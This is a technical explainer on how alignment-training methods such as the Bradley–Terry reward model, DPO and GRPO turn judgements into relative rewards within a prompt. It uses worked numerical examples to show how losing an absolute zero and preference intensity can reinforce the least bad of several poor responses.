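# What alignment training loses when rewards are only relative within a prompt

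## How training turns judgements into relative rewards

A large language model first learns to predict text. In a later stage called alignment training, its developers train it to give helpful, honest and safe answers. People, other models or automatic checkers judge which answers are better, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make better answers more likely. Many of these algorithms give each answer a *relative reward*, a score based only on how it compared with other answers to the same question. This score does not show whether the answers were good or bad as a group, and often does not show how much better the best one was.

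The *prompt*, x, is the text that goes into the model, which may be a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation up to that point. The *response*, y, is the text that comes out. The model samples its words, so one prompt can lead to many responses. Researchers therefore describe the model as a *policy*, π(y | x), which is a probability distribution over responses for every prompt. Training moves probability from some responses to others. A *reward model* is a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r(x, y), which should be higher for responses that the judges would prefer. The *reference policy*, π₀, is the model before this stage of training, and training discourages the policy from moving too far from it. The *candidate set* is the handful of responses to one prompt that a judge compares.

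### Fitting scores to comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, a method that much later work followed. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, some of whom wrote example answers for a first round of fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these pairs.

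Comparisons are popular because they are easier to give than grades. A rater may not know whether a response deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, as Zhao (2026) observes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, and still be confident about which of two is better. Turning such choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model:

chance that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

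Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A gap of 1 makes the higher-scoring response win about 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 about 95%. To fit the reward model, the developer minimises the following quantity over all labelled pairs, with y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher than the rejected one, and large when it scores lower.

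This formula depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt. Adding a different constant to a reward model's scores on each prompt, such as 50 on one and −7 on another, leaves those differences unchanged, and therefore the loss as well. No amount of comparison data can distinguish the original model from the shifted one. This property is called *shift invariance*, and it means that the zero of the reward scale, in Zhao's words, "is arbitrary for each prompt".

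Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by adding a constant to the reward model before the next stage, so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average. The constant shifts every score equally, so it doesn't change how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. Those differences still depend on what the network happened to learn.

### From scores to a policy

With a reward model in hand, the developer looks for the policy that maximises

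average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and β is the price of that movement. The penalty keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is reliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

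π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities on that prompt add up to one. In words: take the reference policy, multiply the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and rescale.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β is 1. A reward gap of 1 turns the even split into 73 to 27, and a gap of 3 turns it into 95 to 5. Subtracting 100 from both rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, because the factor e^(−100) appears in both the numerator and Z(x) and cancels. Multiplying both rewards by three does change the policy, because it widens a gap of 1 to a gap of 3. The objective therefore depends on the size of reward differences. Because one β applies to every prompt, a one-point difference in reward changes the odds by the same factor on each of them.

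With β at 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn that, for this reason, errors that look minor in the reward model can grow at this stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model. They solve the equation above for the reward:

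r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is awkward, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of any difference between two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss contains nothing except such differences. Write m(y) for log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), which is positive when a response has become more likely than it was under the reference policy. Then:

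DPO loss = −log σ(β × (m(y⁺) − m(y⁻)))

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with their relative probability under the reference policy. DPO is possible only because of shift invariance. Rafailov and colleagues treat rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt as equivalent, and prove that equivalent rewards lead to the same preferences and the same best policy.

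DPO also weights each pair by the policy's current error. The update is strong when the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round and fades as the policy comes to rank it correctly. The weight does not measure how much better the preferred response is, since an annotator who found the two responses nearly equal produces the same label as one who found the rejected response dangerous.

### One label per pair

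The Bradley–Terry and DPO losses depend on the size of reward differences, but each label records only which response won. This is *ordinal information*, which gives an order without strengths. *Cardinal information* consists of numbers whose differences measure how strongly one option is preferred to another. The Bradley–Terry model is meant to recover these numbers from how often one response wins. If 80% of judges prefer the first response, the reward gap that best fits the data is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

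To use this route, a developer needs repeated judgements of the same pair. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that real preference datasets typically contain only one per pair. Where there are several, many prominent deployments keep only the majority vote, as Halpern and colleagues note, so a 51% majority is recorded the same way as a unanimous one.

When a pair has only one label, widening the gap between the two responses always lowers the loss a little more, so no finite gap is best. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows this by describing a family of training methods as fitting the gap to a target. The target is infinite for every pair in DPO and the same constant for every pair in IPO, a related method that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one, so neither target depends on how much better the preferred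 response was. In practice, a network can pool similar pairs and recover some information about how often one kind of response is preferred, which no single pair contains.

Even exact frequencies would measure how predictable a choice is, not how important it is. Whitfill and Slocum give two examples. In one, the responses differ only by an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly every judge picks the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model assigns both pairs the same large gap.

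### Scoring a group against its own average

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses during training, and a reward model or checker gives each one a reward. The algorithm usually subtracts a *baseline* from this reward, typically an estimate of the reward expected on that prompt, and weights the update by the difference, called the *advantage*. This makes responses that did better than expected more likely and those that did worse less likely. The standard reason for subtracting a baseline is to make the updates less noisy.

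In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used, a second network learns to supply the baseline. That network is typically about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a *group* of responses to each prompt from the current policy (64 of them in their own experiments) and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

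advantage of a response = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training weights every token in the response by this advantage. The full objective also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

Shao and colleagues remark that the method suits reward models, since those learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. This is fair for subtracting the group mean, which discards an offset that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine. But dividing by the standard deviation also discards the scale of the differences between rewards, which the loss does determine.

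Suppose four responses receive rewards of −9, −8, −7 and −6. The mean is −7.5, and the deviations from it are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Their squares average 1.25, so the standard deviation is about 1.118. Dividing the deviations by it gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Now suppose the rewards are 6, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 7.5, but the deviations and advantages are the same. If a negative reward means a bad answer, training reinforces the least bad of four bad answers as strongly as the best of four good ones.

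Rewards of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 give the same four advantages, so a near tie among the responses can produce as large an update as a wide spread. This second property is *scale invariance*, which means that multiplying every reward on a prompt by the same positive number leaves the advantages unchanged. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), who analyse both properties in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that for very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation in effect gives each prompt its own penalty for leaving the reference policy. The weight of that penalty is β times the standard deviation of the rewards, so the policy can move further from the reference on prompts where its responses score similarly.

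GRPO keeps some information about how rewards are spaced. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 9 give advantages of about −0.85, −0.57, −0.28 and 1.70, so the outlier still stands out. A group of two loses this information. Rewards of 3 and 4 each lie 0.5 from their mean, and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Rewards of 0 and 100 each lie 50 from their mean, and their standard deviation is 50, so the advantages are again −1 and +1. Vojnovic and Yun state the general result that, in a group of two, the advantage is the sign of the reward difference. The update therefore uses only the order of the rewards, however precise they are. Up to constants, the policy then maximises its chance of beating a response from its own earlier version in a pairwise comparison.

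They also examine subtracting the mean without the division. Reward gaps of 1 and 100 then produce advantages of ±0.5 and ±50, and the reward part of the objective is again the average reward of the KL-penalised problem, up to a constant factor.

### Four levels of information

The table sorts the objectives by which changes to the reward have no effect on them. The numbers a(x) and b(x) may differ from prompt to prompt, and a(x) is always positive.

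| What the rewards convey | Changes that make no difference | A statement possible at this level | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Any change that keeps the ranking on each prompt | "B is better than A" | A single label per pair, the usual data for reward models and DPO; GRPO with groups of two |
| Differences on a separate scale for each prompt | A shift and a rescaling per prompt: r becomes a(x) × r + b(x) | "On this prompt, B beats A by three times as much as C beats B" | GRPO with groups of three or more |
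| Differences on a common scale | A shift per prompt: r becomes r + b(x) | "The improvement on this prompt is larger than the improvement on that one" | The Bradley–Terry loss, the KL-penalised objective and the DPO loss, taken as formulas; GRPO without the division |
| A common scale with a common zero | None, apart from a change of unit on all prompts at once | "This response is acceptable, and that response to another prompt is not" | The raw output of a pass/fail checker; ratings against a fixed rubric |

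Bradley–Terry and DPO appear in two rows because their formulas could use more information than their data usually supply. The unit of reward matters less, because multiplying every reward on every prompt by the same number has the same effect on the KL-penalised objective as dividing β by that number, and developers tune β anyway.

Trade-offs between prompts enter when separate scales are converted to a common one. A model can change only so much while staying near its reference policy, and an update that helps on one prompt can hurt on another, so something has to determine which prompts gain at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO training run and found that 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the average loss fell.

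Suppose a developer judges policies by their average reward across prompts. Two reward functions then rank all policies identically if and only if one equals the other multiplied by a single positive number, plus a shift that may vary by prompt. The shift doesn't affect the ranking because it adds the same amount to every policy's average reward. The multiplier must be the same on every prompt because otherwise a gain on one prompt would change in size relative to a loss on another.

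Ordinal data cannot supply that common multiplier. Two policies might differ on only two prompts, with each policy better on one. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would want different policies but give identical comparison labels. Any algorithm that uses only the labels must return the same policy to both developers, so it fails one of them. In the paper's illustration, one model removes a dangerous error from a medical answer, worth 100 units, while its rival improves the wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 units each. Counting wins favours the rival because it does better on two of the three prompts.

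The theorem shows only that no algorithm succeeds for every possible set of preferences, not how badly a given algorithm does on realistic ones. It also concerns a single developer with a single set of preferences, and comparing the gains of different people is a further difficulty.

### When the judge does apply a fixed standard

In mathematics and programming, the reward often comes from a checker that compares a final answer with the known solution or runs a program against tests. A pass is worth 1 and a failure 0. This is a *fixed standard* because "correct" means the same on every prompt, so the raw reward belongs in the bottom row of the table. Using a fixed standard might seem to solve the problem of the missing zero.

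Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the checker's distinction between complete failure and complete success. If all the responses in a group fail, every reward is 0 and the mean is 0, so each difference is 0. If they all pass, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1, so each difference is again 0. The standard deviation is also 0 in both cases, so the formula gives 0/0, which Vojnovic and Yun define as an advantage of zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with *DAPO*, a widely used variant of GRPO, and explains that it keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect response, so that relative advantages are meaningful.

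In a mixed group, passes get positive advantages and failures get negative ones, in agreement with the checker. With one pass among four responses, the pass receives about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. But the size of a response's advantage depends on how the others in its group did. A correct response gets about +2.65 when the other seven in its group fail, and about +0.38 when six of the other seven pass. One argument for this is that the model may learn more from a rare success on a hard prompt. *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out, however, that every failed response in a mixed group gets the same negative advantage, whatever the error and however much of the work was correct.

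Graded rewards let a developer distinguish a near miss from nonsense, but unlike pass/fail rewards, they can also lead training to reinforce failures. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a failed response receives a positive advantage whenever it scores above its group's average. In the first worked example, if zero is the lowest acceptable reward, the responses at −7 and −6 are both failures, but GRPO makes both more likely. Garg and colleagues expect this to happen most often early in training and on difficult tasks, where most attempts fail.

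Their remedy changes only the baseline, by never letting it fall below the threshold for a correct answer. If the threshold is zero and we leave out the division by the standard deviation, the responses at −9, −8, −7 and −6 keep those numbers as their advantages, so training discourages all four, the worst most strongly. The responses at 6, 7, 8 and 9 have a mean above the threshold, so they are still measured against that mean and get advantages of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The two groups therefore no longer get the same advantages. But the method needs a threshold that means the same thing on every prompt, and training a reward model only on comparisons does not ensure one.

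### The missing zero and the missing intensity

Turning judgements into relative rewards loses two distinct kinds of information. The first is the zero, a level of reward that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones on every prompt. The second is *preference intensity*, how much better one response is than another. The two are easy to confuse because GRPO removes both in one calculation, and because the four-level ladder makes it seem that a reward can have a zero only if it already captures intensity.

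A reward signal can have a zero without measuring intensity, or measure intensity without having a zero. A pass/fail checker has a zero but almost no intensity, since a trivial slip and a dangerous error both count as 0. Whitfill and Slocum collected the opposite kind of data by asking annotators how much they would pay to receive the better of two responses instead of the worse. If the answer is five dollars on one prompt and one dollar on another, the first improvement matters five times as much, but the better response may still be dreadful. Fixing one loss therefore doesn't fix the other. A pass mark doesn't treat a medical error as more serious than a spelling error if both fall below it, and measuring intensity better won't stop an algorithm from reinforcing the best of a bad group.

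A reward model may learn something about the zero even though the loss does not train it to. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study this in *Poolwise*, where the task is to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool that spans many prompts. A per-prompt shift does not change which response to a prompt is best, but it does affect selection across prompts because it moves all the responses to that prompt up or down the common list.

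In one experiment, researchers took six existing reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, and subtracted from each score the average score of twelve separately generated responses to the same prompt. This preserves every ranking within a prompt and removes most of the offset between prompts. On HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4, the average rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models, and by at least 0.15 for the three trained on pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss does not constrain the offsets of those three models, but the offsets evidently contained information about which prompts had good responses. Presumably the network picks up general signs of quality while learning to order pairs, and those signs raise or lower the scores of all responses to a prompt together. The loss does not guarantee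 that this will happen or that the resulting offsets will be accurate.

A developer who has ratings can train the offset directly. When a reward model learns by regression on ratings, its error on a prompt has two parts: errors in the differences between responses, and the gap between the average score and the average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise matched models with and without the second part. In the larger of their two model sizes, including it raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points but lowered accuracy at ordering responses within a prompt from 76.1% to 75.3%. A benchmark that only compares responses to the same prompt would therefore have scored the model trained without the second part slightly higher.

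These results concern data selection, where an offset between prompts is clearly useful. In policy training, the offset cancels out of the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective, as shown earlier. Whether losing it does any harm therefore depends on what the actual updates do with a finite group of responses, which may all be bad.

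## What the update does when every candidate is bad

When every response in a candidate set is bad, training on relative rewards makes the least bad one more likely. Exact training on absolute rewards often does the same thing, so the problem isn't specific to relative scoring. Most of the harm comes from what the candidate set leaves out: a good response that the policy rarely produces, responses that nobody labelled, or the option of refusing to answer.

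### When subtracting a constant costs nothing

As shown earlier, adding a constant to every reward on a prompt doesn't change the ideal solution to the KL-penalised objective or a developer's ranking of policies by average reward. Multiplying the rewards on all prompts by the same positive number also preserves the ranking. Whitfill and Slocum prove that only these two changes, alone or combined, preserve it.

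Suppose two reward functions, r₁ and r₂, rank all policies identically. Then the average of r₁ must be an increasing function f of the average of r₂. If we mix two policies, using the first with probability λ and the second otherwise, each average reward is λ times its value under the first policy plus 1 − λ times its value under the second, so f must be a straight line with a positive slope a. The difference r₁ − a × r₂ therefore has the same average under every policy. If it varied between two responses to the same prompt, moving probability from one to the other would change that average, so it can depend only on the prompt. Calling it b(x) gives r₁(x, y) = a × r₂(x, y) + b(x).

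The theorem applies to developers who care about average reward. Whitfill and Slocum derive this focus on average reward from standard axioms, including independence. Independence requires that a developer who prefers one model to another still does so when each is mixed with the same third model. A developer who insists that at most one prompt in a thousand gets a dangerous answer will generally violate independence, because how much one more failure matters then depends on how many there already are.

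Actual training takes steps towards the optimum, and the constant also drops out of the average step. In a policy-gradient method such as GRPO, each sampled response moves the model's parameters in the direction ∇log π(y | x), which raises its log-probability fastest. The weight on that movement is r(x, y) − b, where b is the baseline. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the baseline contributes

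b × Σ π(y | x) ∇log π(y | x) = b × Σ ∇π(y | x) = b × ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log π equals ∇π/π. The second holds because the probabilities add up to one for all parameter values, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The argument works for any network and any b that does not depend on the response being weighted.

GRPO's group mean does depend on that response, since it includes the response's own reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is harmless for ordinary rewards. In a group of K, the difference between a reward and the group mean is (K − 1)/K times the difference between that reward and the mean of the others. The expected update therefore keeps its direction and is scaled by that factor, which is 7/8 in a group of eight and 1/2 in a group of two. The result does not extend to dividing by the standard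 deviation.

To see which responses gain, suppose the policy has one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each possible response, and turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling. Gao and colleagues show that the expected change in a response's logit is then proportional to

π(y) × (r(y) − the policy's average reward)

The logit of any response with a reward above the policy's average rises. Suppose a policy can give only four answers, worth −9, −8, −7 and −6, and gives each equally often. The average is −7.5, so the exact gradient on these absolute rewards raises the logits of the last two. Garg and colleagues' complaint that GRPO reinforces failures therefore applies to ordinary policy gradients as well. Raising those logits is also the right update if the model has to give one of those four answers.

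### A group that misses the good response

The equivalence holds on average over many groups, but each update uses only one group. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A, B and C are all bad, with rewards of −3, −2 and −1, and the policy gives each of them probability 0.3. D is good, with a reward of +2, but has probability 0.1. A group of three sampled responses misses D 73% of the time. Suppose the group for this update contains A, B and C once each.

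For each sampled response with weight w, the update adds w to that response's logit and subtracts w × π(y) from the logit of every response y, including the sampled one. Training averages these changes over the group and here takes one step of size 1.

With mean-centred rewards, the weights are −1, 0 and +1. They sum to zero, so the subtracted terms cancel. A's logit falls by 1/3, C's rises by 1/3, and the other logits stay the same. After rescaling, C has probability 0.405. D's probability falls to 0.097 because C gained more probability than A lost.

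With raw rewards, the weights are −3, −2 and −1. C's own reward lowers its logit by 0.333, but the subtracted terms add 0.6, for a net rise of 0.267. These terms also raise D's logit by 0.2, even though D was not in the group. C's probability now rises to 0.393 and D's to 0.123.

| Baseline subtracted from the rewards | Weights on A, B, C | C after one step | D after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, the group mean | −1, 0, +1 | 0.405 | 0.097 |
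| −1.6, the policy's true average reward | −1.4, −0.4, +0.6 | 0.403 | 0.102 |
| 0, the raw rewards | −3, −2, −1 | 0.393 | 0.123 |
| −10, equivalent to adding 10 to every raw reward | +7, +8, +9 | 0.433 | 0.036 |

C's probability rises in every row, even where its weight is negative, because the larger negative weights on A and B free up probability that C partly absorbs. This step would lower C's probability only if the baseline were above about 9.5, which is far above even D's reward. Garg and colleagues' remedy, with its threshold at zero, would produce the raw-reward row, where all three weights are negative and C's probability still rises.

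The baseline mainly changes what happens to D. Raw negative rewards push probability away from every response in the group and towards everything outside it, which helps if there are better responses outside the group. But this works only if a reward of zero has a definite meaning. The last row shows the same four responses with 10 added to every reward, a change we cannot detect from comparison data, and D loses almost two thirds of its probability. Centring the rewards removes this arbitrary offset from the update.

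Centring also makes up the difference when D is in the group. In a group of A, C and D, it raises D's logit by 0.89, compared with 0.73 for raw rewards. The two methods can therefore agree on average, up to the shrinkage factor, while treating D differently in any one group.

An exact step on the expected gradient, with D included in proportion to its probability, takes C to 0.372 and D to 0.148. C still rises because its reward of −1 is better than the average of −1.6. As A and B become less likely, the average rises above −1, and C then starts to fall. A policy trained on finite groups reaches that point only if it samples D often enough. A group of 64 responses, the size Shao and colleagues used, almost always includes a response with probability 0.1, but misses one with probability 0.001 about 94% of the time.

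### How a low baseline traps the policy

*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) studied this effect before group baselines became common in language-model training. A baseline below the sampled rewards gives every sampled action a positive weight, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat those actions, even if they were poor choices. The paper calls this *committal* behaviour. A high baseline makes the sampled actions less likely and the others more likely.

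They tested this with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy began with less than 1% of its probability on the best action and about 88% on the worst. They compared two baselines that differed by 1 but made the updates equally noisy. All 15 runs with the higher baseline ended at the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7. In a simpler problem with two actions, they proved that a negative baseline gives the policy a nonzero chance of choosing the worse action forever.

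These problems are tiny, and the training rule differs from GRPO's by dividing each update by the probability of the sampled action. Still, they show that a baseline can affect training in ways other than by changing the noise. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the policy's true average reward as the baseline can guarantee convergence to the best policy under the same kind of rule. It attributes this to less aggressive individual updates, which may matter more than the reduction in noise.

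A group mean estimates that true average, and it has an important advantage over a separately trained network. As *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues, all the responses in a group answer the same question, so comparing them cancels out the question's difficulty, which a separate network would have to estimate and could get wrong. But the paper goes too far in claiming that the group "never estimates". The mean of A, B and C is −2, while the policy's true average is −1.6. The estimate is too low because the group missed D, so the update commits the policy most firmly when the good response is missing.

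### Hard prompts under pass/fail rewards

With a pass/fail checker, a group in which every response fails produces no update, so training doesn't reinforce the least bad failure, but the policy also learns nothing from that prompt. In groups of eight, all eight responses fail 43% of the time when the policy's pass rate is 0.1, and 92% of the time when it is 0.01.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, examine the groups that remain, which contain at least one pass and one failure. They prove that, in these mixed groups, correct responses to hard prompts get too little credit on average and wrong responses to easy prompts get too small a penalty. If the true pass rate is 0.1, for example, the mean of a mixed group of eight is always too high, because it is at least 0.125, and it averages about 0.176. A correct response should then have an advantage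 of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, but it gets about 0.79 on average. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error.

The title overstates the problem. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the group mean is unbiased when all groups count, including those that produce no update. The figure of 0.79 is almost seven eighths of 0.9, so nearly all the shortfall is the harmless shrinkage from including a response in its own baseline. Because all-pass and all-fail groups contribute nothing, leaving them out cannot change the direction of a prompt's expected update. It can change how much weight that prompt gets relative to others, depending on whether the algorithm replaces the missing groups and with what. The real loss for a very hard prompt is that most of its groups produce no update.

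### Labelled pairs and the responses nobody labelled

DPO usually works from a fixed dataset of pairs, so a good response missing from the data stays missing. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, explain what happens to the missing responses by splitting the DPO loss in two. Write Δ for β × (m(y⁺) − m(y⁻)), the gap that the loss tries to widen. Because log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ,

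−log σ(Δ) = −Δ/2 + ½ × (−log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ))

The term −Δ/2, which Guo and colleagues call the optimizer, raises the preferred response with a score of +½ and lowers the rejected one with a score of −½. The rest, the regularizer, does not depend on which response is labeled preferred. It is smallest when Δ is zero and grows as the policy's odds between the two responses move away from the reference policy's in either direction.

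When a candidate set has more than two responses, each response's score is its chance of beating a randomly chosen member of the set, minus one half. These scores always average zero. If C beats both A and B, B beats A, and each response ties with itself, the scores are +1/3 for C, 0 for B and −1/3 for A. Three terrible responses would get the same scores as three excellent ones ranked in the same order.

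The update's effect on responses outside the candidate set depends on the regularizer. In its full form, the regularizer covers every pair of possible responses, including unlabelled ones. Guo and colleagues prove that at the best policy, if one exists, the probability of every unlabelled response changes by the same factor relative to the reference policy. The factor is larger for responses with positive scores and smaller for those with negative scores. The winner of a pair therefore becomes more likely relative to every unlabelled response, even when the winner is bad and the unlabelled response is good.

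Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.3 to a bad winner, 0.3 to a worse loser and 0.4 to a good response that nobody labelled. If β is 1 and the regularizer has a coefficient of 2 and weights the three responses equally, the best policy gives them probabilities of about 0.58, 0.10 and 0.32. The good response loses a fifth of its probability even though nobody judged it.

Ordinary DPO computes the regularizer only on the labelled pairs, because covering all possible responses would be intractable. The loss then depends only on Δ. If the log-probabilities of both responses fall by the same amount, neither Δ nor the loss changes. The loss therefore constrains the gap between the two log-probabilities but not their overall level, a problem Guo and colleagues call *likelihood underdetermination*.

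*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the DPO loss can approach its minimum when the rejected response's probability approaches zero, almost regardless of the preferred response's probability. In the paper's example, the reference policy gives the preferred response probability 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, and β is 1. Doubling only the preferred response's probability, to 0.8, gives a loss of about 0.41. Halving it to 0.2 while cutting the rejected response's probability to 0.001 gives a much lower loss, about 0.02, even though this moves about 0.3 of the probability to responses outside the data.

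The DPO loss allows the probabilities of both responses to fall, but does not by itself cause this. If every response had its own independent logit, a DPO step would raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the rejected one. In a real network, responses share parameters, so lowering the probability of one can also lower that of another that resembles it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with single-word answers. Each model was trained with DPO on one prompt asking whether it agreed with a statement, with one preferred and one rejected answer. When a small model, OLMo-1B, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" was among the answers that became more likely.

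In their explanation, the network represents each word as a vector, and the update follows the difference between the vectors for the preferred and rejected words. If the two words are similar, most of what they share cancels. The remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred word and may favour a word with the opposite meaning. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the network's internal representations to derive a similarity score that identifies which pairs cause the most trouble.

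The effect can undo safety training. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts lowered its refusal rate on a safety benchmark from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with the most similar responses prevented this drop. The preferred responses were the right ones, so the failure can occur even with good candidates and requires only a loss that decreases as the gap between preferred and rejected responses widens.

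Guo and colleagues approximate the full regularizer by treating all unlabelled responses as one combined response that has all the remaining probability. This fixes the overall level, so the two labelled responses can no longer both become less likely without a penalty. But the policy still gets no signal that the winner of a bad pair was bad.

### When correctness ties, minor rewards decide

Developers often add small rewards for brevity or correct formatting to a pass/fail reward. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *EFRame* that these small rewards can dominate the update when every response in a group fails. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, brevity earns a bonus of up to 0.04, and four wrong answers get bonuses of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. GRPO scales these small differences up to the same advantages as in the earlier example, from about −1.34 to 1.34, so it strongly reinforces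 the shortest wrong answer for being short.

The same bonuses hardly matter if one answer is correct. Suppose the answer with the 0.01 bonus is correct, so its total reward is 1.01. Its advantage is about 1.73, and the three wrong answers get advantages between −0.60 and −0.55. In the all-wrong group, the advantages of neighbouring answers differ by 0.89, so a 0.01 difference in brevity bonus has almost forty times as much effect as it does here. GRPO has the same problem when all the answers are correct, because it penalises the longer ones.

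Most of the damage here comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean alone would give the four wrong answers weights between −0.015 and +0.015, so the minor reward would have little effect. Wang and colleagues used only pass/fail rewards in their GRPO training, which again gives every answer in an all-wrong group zero weight.

### Rewards that come from the group itself

So far each reward has depended only on its own response, but some methods score a response by the share of the other responses in its group that it beats. With four responses and no ties, these win rates are always 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so their average is always one half. The average stays the same whether training makes every response excellent or every response dangerous, so a developer watching this reward could not tell which had happened.

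Win rates also break the argument that the group baseline leaves the expected update unchanged. That argument needs the other responses' rewards to be independent of the response being weighted, but one response's win is another's loss. Gao and colleagues prove that in such cases the expected GRPO update follows

the response's effect on its own reward − 1/(K − 1) × its effect on its groupmates' total reward

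If a better response raises its own expected win rate by δ, its groupmates' win rates fall by δ in total, so the group's average stays the same and has no gradient. GRPO nevertheless counts the change as δ + δ/(K − 1), or K/(K − 1) times the response's own gain. Gao and colleagues describe this as a zero-sum tournament, in which each response gets credit for beating its groupmates.

The policy may still improve in a tournament, because training makes responses that usually beat its current ones more likely. If judges prefer better responses, quality should rise. But the opponents change along with the policy, so the reward cannot show how much the policy has improved or whether its responses are acceptable.

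Giving every response in the group the same penalty when none is acceptable doesn't solve this problem, because subtracting the group mean removes the penalty. The same is true of any reward that the whole group shares, including one for containing at least one correct response.

Gao and colleagues tested their theory on a task where responses have to be judged as a set. They asked a 9-billion-parameter model to answer survey questions as a random adult from a given country, and rewarded it for reproducing the spread of real answers. The reward penalised responses for matching others in their group too often. With groups of two, this penalty has no effect under GRPO, because two matching responses both receive it and it cancels. As predicted, the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and its squared error on unseen questions rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Crediting each response with what it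 added to the group's total reward brought the error down to 0.08. That correction recovers the collective reward, but someone still has to supply a reward that is low when the whole group is bad.

### Refusing, deferring and meeting a threshold

A model can often do better than give the least bad answer. It can refuse, say that it does not know, or pass the question to a person. A score that only compares attempted answers cannot be used to tell when one of these would be better, because it gives the same results whether all the attempts are good or all are bad.

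Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, describe this problem in *best-of-N* selection, where the model generates N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one to show the user. A reward model trained only on pairs of responses has no threshold for rejecting them all. Generating more responses can make this worse on hard prompts. In Rho and Lee's experiments, the number of unacceptable responses returned more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32, presumably because the reward model had more chances to overrate a bad response.

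They add a missing option to the data by letting annotators reject every response. The reward for a response then becomes

R(x, y) = log(chance of choosing y / chance of rejecting them all)

Suppose annotators who see A, B and C choose them 3%, 7% and 20% of the time, and reject all three in the remaining 70%. The rewards are about −3.1, −2.3 and −1.3. C is still the best of the three, but its negative reward means that annotators reject all three more often than they choose C. A reward of zero now means that a response is as attractive as no response. The quality needed to reach zero can vary, since a factual question may demand more accuracy than a request for a story, but "acceptable" means the same thing across prompts.

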